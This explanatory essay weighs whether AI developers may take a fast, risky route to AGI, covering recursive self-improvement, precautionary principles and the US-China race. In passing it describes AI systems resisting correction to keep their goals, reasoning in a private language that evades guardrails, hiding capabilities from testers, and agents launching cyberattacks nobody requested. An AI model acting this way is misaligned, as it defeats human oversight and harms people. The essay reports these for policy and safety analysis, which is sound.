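# Rejecting a faster route to AGI on safety grounds

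## The choice between a fast route and a slower one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across most intellectual work. A developer faces a choice between a fast route and a slower one when it has a method that would probably produce AGI and is quicker and easier than the alternatives, but carries a serious chance of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. A slower route would reach AGI, or most of its benefits, later and with less of that risk. People who agree on this description still disagree about whether a developer may take the fast route, whether it should, and whether refusing would change anything.

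The choice was hypothetical for decades, but by September 2026 people inside the leading AI companies were describing it as one they faced. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, who wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes. Two days later Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, OpenAI's close rival, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." His resignation over this approach suggests that he thought it could work.

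### Will it work, can it be safe, can anyone stop it?

Arguments about a dangerous method often conflate three questions that call for different evidence: whether the method is technically feasible, whether people can control the result, and whether anyone can stop others from using it. A method is technically feasible if it can produce a system with the intended capabilities, whether or not that system is safe. Prototypes, test scores and performance trends help answer the first question but provide much less evidence about control. Whether anyone can stop others from using the method depends on how many groups have the money and skill, who can watch them, and what laws or agreements bind them.

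The fact that a method works doesn't establish that someone will build it, though people often infer this and conclude that refusing to build it is pointless. Critics who think a method is dangerous may be tempted into the reverse mistake of arguing that it will never work. If it does work, they lose credibility about the danger too.

The safety question is largely one of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Some early definitions required more. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2014 called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values," and Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who defined an aligned system as a smarter-than-human one that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein thought it was not enough for a system to appear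 to meet this standard, and that its builders also need a theory of why their confidence is justified. Nielsen points out that people disagree about which values to aim at, and that aligning one system does nothing to align the systems that rivals build. The second difficulty concerns prevention as much as safety.

### An early statement from 2008

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), described something close to this choice, in a blog post of 7 December 2008. He listed five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence:

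1. Buy as much computing power as the human brain has, and run the best available neural networks on it.
2. Wait for the internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Load a computer with an enormous stock of common-sense facts.
4. Scan the brain and build a duplicate from its parts.
5. Evolve AI by simulating natural selection.

He granted that the last two would eventually work, although evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon. But he objected on safety grounds, arguing that even if people could build AI without understanding it, they "wouldn't be able to predict any kind of positive outcome from it." He proposed understanding intelligence first, but did not estimate how long that would take or say what rivals would do in the meantime.

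Yudkowsky made no such concession about neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting very large numbers of internal values. When someone asked whether he used them, he answered, "I think emphatically not." A day earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that raw data plus the right mathematical architecture could yield human-level intelligence. Hanson was Yudkowsky's opponent in an online debate that the two later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

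Today's leading systems came from neural networks that nobody fully understands. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark note in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that all current frontier models (the most capable ones) use one neural network architecture, the Transformer. The success of these models partly supports Hanson, who also held that an AI would have to inherit a vast amount of human knowledge, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. More broadly, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that AI researchers used to find that their methods worked less well than they had hoped, but that recently some methods have worked much better than anyone expected.

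Yudkowsky was wrong to doubt that neural networks were feasible, but that error doesn't affect his safety objection, which assumed that the method would work. Evidence that people can predict how such systems will behave would count against the objection, and so far the evidence is mixed. Taken literally, his claim now looks too strong, since companies train models that mostly do what their makers intend, and Anthropic describes misalignment in present models as rare. But Conitzer observes that the last two years brought several new kinds of safety failure in leading models, and he is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. The most important prediction also concerns systems more capable than any yet tested.

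Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether testing could provide that prediction. Hanson supposed that if every project took the problem seriously, each would isolate its creations, test their values and slow development enough to keep track of it. Yudkowsky answered that testing would not solve the problem, because the situations in which people test a system are not a fair sample of those in which it will later act. A self-improving system would also have to keep its goals intact through perhaps a billion successive changes to itself. Hanson asked why watching a system develop through near-human levels would reveal nothing useful about its values beyond them. A developer might be able to take a fast route in careful steps if behavior carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. Otherwise, passing the tests offers little reassurance, and the case for understanding the system first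 is much stronger.

### The routes now in dispute

In 2026, "fast" and "slower" can refer to several different contrasts, and a project may be fast in one sense and slower in another.

The most urgent choice is between AI research that AI systems run and research whose pace humans set. The faster route depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and predicted an "intelligence explosion." According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware together, so long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It does not require a program that rewrites its own code. Heavy use of AI in research does not by itself show that such a loop is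 under way.

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy. In mid-2026 it wrote that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term more loosely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes him applying it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and saying that the process "is starting to happen across the industry." Both statements can be true because they use different definitions. Conitzer met the same ambiguity in October 2026, in a working group that was trying to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Its members found that they first had to settle whether the term applies if humans still do some of the steps, or only supply hardware and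 approve proposals.

Anthropic's authors expect that in the fully autonomous version, the supply of computing power would largely determine the pace, while humans moved to oversight and checking. The rare faults of today's models might then compound as each model builds the next. They also consider the opposite possibility, that well-aligned models would find solutions humans have missed. On the human-paced route, people keep progress slow enough to understand and check. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," warning that development may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories asked the US government to support an international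 effort to build the tools that deliberate pacing would need, which falls short of asking for a slowdown now.

A second dispute concerns autonomous agents. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions such as browsing the web, running code, or handing work to other agents. A non-agentic system answers questions or makes predictions and leaves the actions to people. Agents are the faster way to get useful work from AI, and AI-run research depends on them. Non-agentic systems can also be turned into agents. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could only produce text on its own, but developers soon connected it to tools that let it browse the web and carry out chemistry experiments. Developers who build a non-agentic system therefore also have to consider what others will connect to it.

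Developers also choose the form in which a system reasons. Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, which a person or another program can read for signs of trouble. A developer could instead let a model reason in internal numbers or its own notation. The model might then reason more efficiently, but without this check. Conitzer quotes a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book in which an AI's thoughts end up in "something of a different language" and guardrails that look for bad thoughts no longer catch them. The story is fiction and doesn't show how likely this is, but the mechanism is clear.

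The oldest contrast is Yudkowsky's, between training opaque systems and designing ones that people understand. It is unclear whether the second, slower route exists. According to *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010), this depends on whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as much of physics does, or are a collection of special tricks. If simple principles suffice, people might design AI transparent enough to be demonstrably safe even far above the human level. Otherwise, they should expect black boxes too complicated for proofs or advance control.

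Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence weakly favored the view that intelligence rests on simple principles. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could get more intelligence by adding more of the same tissue. Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives. But these findings fit the success of ever larger neural networks equally well, and having a simple recipe for growing a capable system is different from understanding the system. Salamon and colleagues also argued that if intelligence is easy to understand, human-level AI would come with little warning and might improve abruptly afterward. Progress could therefore be very fast at the end of the slower route, even after years of theoretical work.

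### Changing the order, and what may be inevitable

One response to these disputes is to change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002 for trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For AGI, that would mean putting money and talent into alignment, monitoring and safer designs while holding back the fast route. Pacing instead limits how fast the most capable systems improve.

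Nielsen objects that informed people often disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield, for example, may make a country more willing to strike first because it feels safe. The hardest example he gives for the principle is superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom listed it in 2002 among the technologies worth promoting because it could help against other threats, such as destructive nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that it would make those threats worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Using the principle to choose a route therefore requires a prior judgment about what AGI will do, and someone who expects AGI to be mainly protective can use the principle to justify the fast route.

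Bostrom also gave the best-known argument that such technologies will be developed anyway. His Technological Completion Conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He reasons that general progress keeps making neglected technologies easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough. He notes that the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too hard to reach however long people try, or if people are able to develop it but never do.

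A person could accept the conjecture and still reject the fast route. The conjecture is about capabilities and gives no dates, so AGI that arrives by a slower route fulfills it just as well. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies appear and on the institutions around them.

His 2002 paper contains a more challenging claim, that it is "probably impossible" to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen finds this too dismissive of partial measures. He writes that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He adds that commercial potential is not fixed, because public opposition can raise a technology's costs until nobody develops it. A ban that only delays the fast route may be enough for someone who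 wants the slower one to reach AGI first.

### An example with numbers

As an invented example, suppose the fast route would deliver AGI in 2 years with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the slower route would deliver it in 10 years with a 5% chance. Assume for now that both routes are certain to work and that nothing else changes. The developer is then weighing a 15-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe against an eight-year delay in whatever good AGI would do.

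The risk stays at 5% only if nobody else takes the fast route during those ten years. If a rival takes it and runs the same 20% risk, the developer who refused faces that risk anyway.

If the fast route has a 50% chance of producing AGI, rather than being certain to work, and only a working AGI can cause the catastrophe, then the overall chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of AGI without catastrophe is 40%. If new results show that the method does work, both figures double, to 20% and 80%, but the chance that a working AGI causes a catastrophe is still 20%.

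## The case for refusing a route that works

A simpler case has the same odds as that example. Suppose an engineer has built a machine with an 80% chance of curing all disease and a 20% chance of killing everyone on Earth. Someone can agree that the machine works and that switching it on would most likely turn out wonderfully, and still hold that the engineer has no right to take this chance with other people's lives, especially if a safer machine might come later.

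The argument for refusing the fast route to AGI is that a catastrophe would be irreversible and would fall on everyone, and the people at risk have not agreed to it. Being able to build a system does not make it permissible to build it. The developer therefore has to show beforehand that the system is safe enough, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. A person can accept this argument and still think a catastrophe is unlikely.

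### A mistake that nobody could correct

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting early versions fail and fixing what went wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, doubts that this will work for AI far more capable than people. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, many alignment problems will not appear in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on "the first critical try." An AI with the wrong goals would also have a reason to resist correction, since it would be less likely to achieve those goals if developers changed them.

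In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 to the first nuclear test. Before that test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them examined the question and thought it very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, after the test, still called further work "highly desirable." In 2023, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, added that more research was needed, and released it. Nothing terrible followed in either case, but the people who decided to go ahead did not know that beforehand.

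Irreversibility matters even to someone with no special aversion to risk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that decision-makers who may learn more later should give extra weight to options they can reverse. A developer who holds back the fast route can still take it next year, knowing more, whereas taking it now could kill everyone and leave no chance to try the slower one. This argument weakens if the developer learns nothing by waiting, or if a rival builds the system in the meantime. Waiting also does irreversible harm, because some people will die before AGI can help develop cures.

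### Staking other people's lives

Häggström compares AI developers with a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge just as it starts to rise. The driver asks the family in the back seat whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would decline. Häggström writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, unlike the driver, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking. He grants that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but far more lives are at stake and nobody knows the odds. He was writing about the coming release of GPT-5, which did not cause a catastrophe, so his argument now depends on what later systems might do.

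A large reward changes what risks people would accept for themselves. A commenter on *The costs of caution* guesses that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of a fatal crash to fly to a random country, but that opinions would divide if the destination were a utopia without disease or conflict. The commenter's main ethical worry is that AI imposes the risk on everyone, whatever they would have chosen. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* about people who would gamble on AGI to help the sick. He says nobody seems to have asked the sick whether they want their families put in danger for a possible cure.

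The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people put one another at risk all the time. A driver may run someone over, and a person with flu may pass it on. Risking other people's deaths is therefore not enough to rule out a route, and the argument has to be quantitative. He is right that consent can't be an absolute requirement. But drivers impose small risks on one another, under rules that legislatures set. A developer on the fast route would impose a large risk on billions of people who have no say in the rules.

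Consent is harder to define. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued that no large project can go ahead if every person has a veto, and that anything less than a veto is not informed consent. Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, does not fit engineering on this scale, and asks instead for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants humanity as a whole to make any decision to build such systems. A majority vote would still expose the people who voted no to the risk, and an election in one country would leave out everyone else.

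A change to the machine shows how much consent matters. Suppose it treats only people who step inside, curing four in five and killing the rest. If everyone on Earth chose to use it, a fifth of humanity would die, which is also the expected death toll of the original machine. But each person would have accepted the risk, and humanity would survive. Anyone who would allow this version and forbid the original cares about something besides the expected number of deaths.

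Some writers extend the argument to AGI that does what its makers intend. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 forum post, compares deploying it to drugging a short-sighted stranger and correcting their eyesight without asking. Even if the operation succeeds, the surgeon has taken away the patient's choice. The post argues that many people would fight to stop an AI that imposed someone else's values on them. A commenter replied that, by the same basic argument, industrialization would have been wrong too, since it changed the lives of people who never agreed to it, though it made many of them better off. Lack of consent is a stronger objection to imposing a serious risk of death than to social change in general.

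### Being able to build it

Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible," echoing a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Manhattan Project's laboratory. Häggström quotes Altman to illustrate why companies continue, and adds that explaining a behavior does not excuse it. Technical success can even strengthen the case for refusing, because a working prototype removes the protection that the chance of failure provided.

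*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) questions whether building AGI would be worthwhile even if it succeeded. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already face dangers of their own making. Klotz infers that the long-term value of general intelligence is uncertain, that even a well-aligned AGI might carry the same dangers, and that its makers therefore have a duty to be cautious. But people value many things besides how long a species lasts, and the argument applies equally to the slower route.

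### How safe is safe enough?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes putting the burden of proof on developers as requiring evidence of safety up to a set standard. That standard can fall short of certainty. The requirement would replace a system in which critics must prove harm before anyone can stop a project. It would also give developers a reason to study whether their product is safe, which they have a reason to avoid if they may proceed until someone proves harm. Häggström thinks present tests could not meet a serious standard, because testers cannot try every situation and a capable model might hide what it can do.

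In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell bases a safety standard for AI on nuclear power. He reasons that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow," which implies a present risk of roughly one in a thousand a year.

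The people running AI companies have given higher figures. According to the same article, Amodei put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm at 25%, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 10%. Spread evenly over a decade, these would come to between 1% and 3% a year. They are personal judgments about catastrophic harm in general, so they are not directly comparable with a reactor's failure rate, but even a large error would not close the gap. Russell's scale also favors developers, since it treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times as serious as a meltdown.

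Another proposed limit comes from the space shuttle. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure for *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers that target as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. It is a thousand times higher than the top of Russell's range, although NASA's figure was per launch and his is per year. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA engineers about the real risk, they put it near 1 in 100. The gap between the two figures is a good reason to have someone other than the builder's management check the risk estimate.

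The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would set a higher limit. He would let AI development continue if the chance of extinction were below 2%, because he hopes that AI would save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly less than half.

### What each position would forbid

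Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, want the broadest ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and knowledge, everyone will die. They propose a treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. They still object to the route rather than the goal. They say it would be a tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, and they want people to take the time to do it properly.

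The most vulnerable part of the argument is the confidence of MIRI's research leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) replies that nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or how the world will change before anyone builds one. For example, developers might use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, and cheap models to watch them for signs of malice. But Kraus adds that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. Russell's argument would still hold if Yudkowsky and Soares had overstated the risk a thousandfold.

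Aguirre, a physicist, would forbid AGI, which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He would let developers keep building "Tool AI," which can be very capable but lacks the full combination. To enforce the ban, he proposes legal caps on computing power, with limits built into the chips, and strict liability for developers whose systems have all three properties. The most capable systems would need guarantees of safety and control before development began. Proof of alignment alone would not satisfy him, because an obedient AGI could still concentrate power in a few companies or lead a rival state to attack.

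Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence." A developer would then be allowed to use a fast method if it could show that the method met those limits. All of these proposals rely on governments. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

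### Gardiner's conditions for precaution

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting on a serious threat before the science is settled. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This rules out one excuse for delay but prescribes little. The statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further. It calls for precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and requires a democratic process that considers every alternative, including doing nothing.

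Scientists dispute whether AI poses a threat of extinction at all. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of international law, argues that the precautionary principle can apply despite such a dispute, so AI could in theory require precautionary regulation. Which precautions to take remains an open question.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more exact rule in 2006. It uses maximin, which means comparing the worst outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks the $50. As a general rule it is far too timid, since it would also prefer a choice worth 7 or 6 to one worth 15 or 5. Gardiner therefore limited it to cases that meet four conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls's work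 on justice:

1. People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their knowledge is extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are credible.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that any single rule can capture precaution and argues that several practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better. Gardiner's conditions are still useful here because they make clear what someone has to believe about AGI before the worst case should decide the matter.

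**Unknown probabilities.** AGI only partly meets this condition. Nobody can work out the chance of catastrophe from past cases, and informed estimates run from a few percent to more than 90%. *'We simply do not know'*, an essay on regulation under uncertainty, asks how anyone could choose between 10% and 60% for the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. But it also argues that complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can often put upper and lower bounds on a risk. If the lower bound for AGI were 10%, Russell would not need maximin to reject it. And someone who is more than 90% sure of extinction cannot claim that the probability is unknown.

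The disease machine fails this condition because the engineer knows the odds. A calculation of expected years of life might even favor switching it on. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, the machine breaks even when a cure for all disease would raise that to 50, since 0.8 × 50 = 40. The reasons to refuse are that this calculation leaves out future generations, whom the machine might prevent from ever existing, and gives no weight to consent. Gardiner's rule adds nothing to these reasons.

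Extinction plainly qualifies as an unacceptable outcome, but refusal also has to guarantee a tolerable minimum. In the earlier example, the slower route carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, so its worst outcome is the same as the fast route's, and maximin cannot separate them. Strictly applied, the rule is a better argument for not building AGI at all than for building it slowly. Someone who prefers the slower route has to argue that a 5% risk is better than a 20% risk, which relies on the probabilities that maximin ignores.

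Precaution should apply only to credible threats, because otherwise tiny chances of enormous harm would determine every decision. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. A rule against every such chance would forbid crossing streets. Multiplying probabilities by deaths creates a similar problem. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, or 10 billion if we also count the 10 quadrillion people who might live on Earth in the future. Häggström takes the 8,000 very seriously but does not think the calculation alone can forbid a project. The case against the fast route doesn't depend on resolving this, because the risks under discussion are far higher than one in a million. A critic who thinks they are that small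 disagrees mainly about the size of the danger, rather than about precaution.

The hardest condition to meet is that there must be little to gain. Gardiner thought that climate change met it because the cost of prevention was bearable. Gardiner (2004) had earlier quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who put that cost at about 2% of output and calculated that it would delay the doubling of Americans' incomes from 2060 to 2062. Giving up AGI could mean losing much more. *'We simply do not know'* warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also give up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

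The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently. On his reading, it holds whenever an outcome is too bad for any gain to outweigh, so extinction would satisfy it automatically. But the engineer would then have to leave the disease machine off even if the risk were one in 10,000, which many sick people would find hard to accept.

A better defense compares the fast route with the slower one rather than with no progress at all. Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. Researchers can keep developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines with help from AI built for narrow medical purposes, and Aguirre expects much the same from Tool AI. If they are right, the only losses from refusing the fast route are the delay and whatever only AGI could provide. The delay is a serious loss to anyone who dies during it. Yudkowsky suggests preserving these people's brains until medicine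 can revive them, but nobody has yet been revived this way.

Another rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to lost gains. It picks the option that would leave the decision-maker with the least regret in the worst case. Suppose the fast route is worth 100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it does not, while the slower one is worth 80 either way. Choosing the slower route would leave a developer at most 20 worse off than the better choice, while choosing the fast route could leave them 1,080 worse off. The rule favors refusal here, but that result depends heavily on the invented figures. It would favor the fast route if the benefits lost by refusing were greater than the harm of a catastrophe.

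### When refusing is dangerous too

Precaution can also count against refusal. Aaronson would tolerate a 2% risk because humanity might die of something else without AI's help, and Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good." A rule against every option that could credibly lead to disaster might forbid both building AGI and refusing to build it.

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a version of the precautionary principle is usable only if it does not also condemn the precaution it recommends. Supporters of refusal therefore have to apply the same standard of evidence to the risks of taking the faster route and the risks of refusing it. If they count a plausible scenario in which AI takes over, they must also count an equally plausible one in which a pandemic spreads that AI could have stopped. They then have to compare how likely, how bad, and how reversible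 the outcomes are.

Steel also found that slow responses to emerging threats had often led to lasting harm. By contrast, in many supposed cases of excessive precaution, governments had imposed no regulation or only mild, easily reversed rules, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. His cases suggest that societies more often err by waiting too long to act, but a worldwide halt to AGI would be far more burdensome than a warning label.

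Refusing the faster route keeps its advantage if it lowers the risk and leaves that route available later. A developer that stops alone may do neither, and it also loses influence over how its rivals build AGI.

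## The case for taking the fast route

Even people who fear AGI worry that if a careful developer alone refuses the fast route, someone less careful may take it instead. Some of them conclude that careful developers should take it themselves. Other supporters of the route argue that AGI will arrive whatever anyone decides, or that it would do too much good to hold back over an unproven danger. People often treat these as one argument, although their premises differ and partly conflict. In each argument, supporters also take a method's success to show something different: that rivals will succeed with it, that nobody can prevent it, or that it will bring benefits.

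### Getting there before someone less careful

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that some OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic because they were alarmed at how fast OpenAI was moving. They then set out to build the same kind of AI. Amodei (2026) restates their reasoning as a dilemma in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If careful developers hold back, people lose the benefits or authoritarian governments get the technology instead, but going too fast is reckless. The founders looked for a middle way, a "race to the top" in Amodei's words, in which a company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and makes its rivals compete on safety.

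In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained how this should work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. They also compete with it for staff. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He claims that Anthropic's existence lowers the total risk from AI.

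Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But one of his reasons for not stopping is to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage on China from his September essay, where he writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that US companies are preventing. He thinks that even if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants democracies to slow down by no more than the length of their lead.

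In June 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House "AI czar" who still advises President Trump, told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He warned that it could lose the race if it set up an agency to approve AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American systems in blind tests of one kind of coding. Sacks responded that other countries would ignore American rules if the United States slowed itself down with regulation (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

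Sacks takes a working Chinese model this close to the frontier as evidence that an American company can't assume its own refusal would keep a capability out of the world. Amodei's argument justifies the fast route only for a developer that is safer than its rivals, and he wants laws to check whether it is. Sacks's argument mainly requires the winner to be American, so it would cover a careless American company as well as a careful one. He wants "permissionless innovation" with targeted measures against particular risks.

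### When joining in is the lesser evil

In the earlier example, the fast route carried a 20% risk of catastrophe and the slower one 5%. Suppose a careful developer could take the fast route at a risk of 15%. If it refuses, a rival takes the fast route at 20% risk with probability *p*, and otherwise everyone waits for the slower one. The risk after refusing is then 20*p* + 5(1 − *p*) percent, which is more than 15% only if *p* is above two-thirds. To lower the risk by taking the fast route, the developer therefore has to be right that a rival is fairly likely to take it otherwise, and that its own risk would be only 15%. If competition pushed its own risk up to 20%, taking the fast route would not lower the risk at any value of *p*.

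This calculation assumes that AGIs built after the first add no risk. If the rival finishes a year later and runs its own independent 20% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%. The careful developer would have added its own 15% risk without reducing the rival's. To avoid this, it has to use its lead to reduce the rival's risk. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly.

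The leader might also use its head start to slow down. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats a tight race as the most dangerous case, because both sides would abandon caution for fear of losing. Amodei made a similar argument in 2025, when ChinaTalk asked how he could warn against races and also want to restrict China's supply of chips. He answered that the two "aren't really opposed," since he was worried about a race between equals. A lead helps in this way only if the leader is willing to slow down, and someone who thinks every month counts will not be.

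Joining the race may also speed it up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He thinks the better practices don't justify the faster race, because he finds even Anthropic's "woefully inadequate." Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that a company can influence others to some extent without leading. His account therefore supports being among the leading companies more strongly than being first.

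Outsiders also have a reason to distrust a company that says it must build the technology because it is the careful one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. This makes Anthropic's opinion of its own care weak evidence, though it doesn't show that Amodei, its CEO, is insincere or wrong. Amodei has partly accepted the point by promising outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

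Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a "lead in AI" would consist of. A country might have the best model for mathematics and still lag in robots, factories or cyber defense. It would need minerals, energy, trained engineers and organized forces to turn a better model into military dominance. He also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it would obey China's government. The accusation is only partly fair, because the passage he quotes begins with the risk that Chinese systems would be misaligned. The assumption that US companies are preventing misalignment is more doubtful. In the same essay, Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents carrying out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and he says that similar but milder incidents have happened at Anthropic.

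Sacks's argument depends on how much safety measures would slow American companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would change the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If those figures are right, Sacks's argument supports opposing a long one-sided pause, but hardly supports opposing testing requirements. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the cause.

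Sacks has not always treated delay as unacceptable. When Amodei and other chief executives called for a slower pace in September, he asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is an odd question from someone who thinks every month counts, unless he expected the companies to keep going. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, gives Anthropic's answer that a pause by one company would change the front-runner without creating the missing wider public deliberation.

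### Predicting a race and causing one

On September 8, 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes the remark in an article urging the government to test whether China would cooperate. Bessent was predicting what China would do, but Chinese officials could also hear his remark as a statement of what the United States intends. If they conclude that the United States will never slow down, they have less reason to slow down themselves, and his remark will have helped make the prediction come true.

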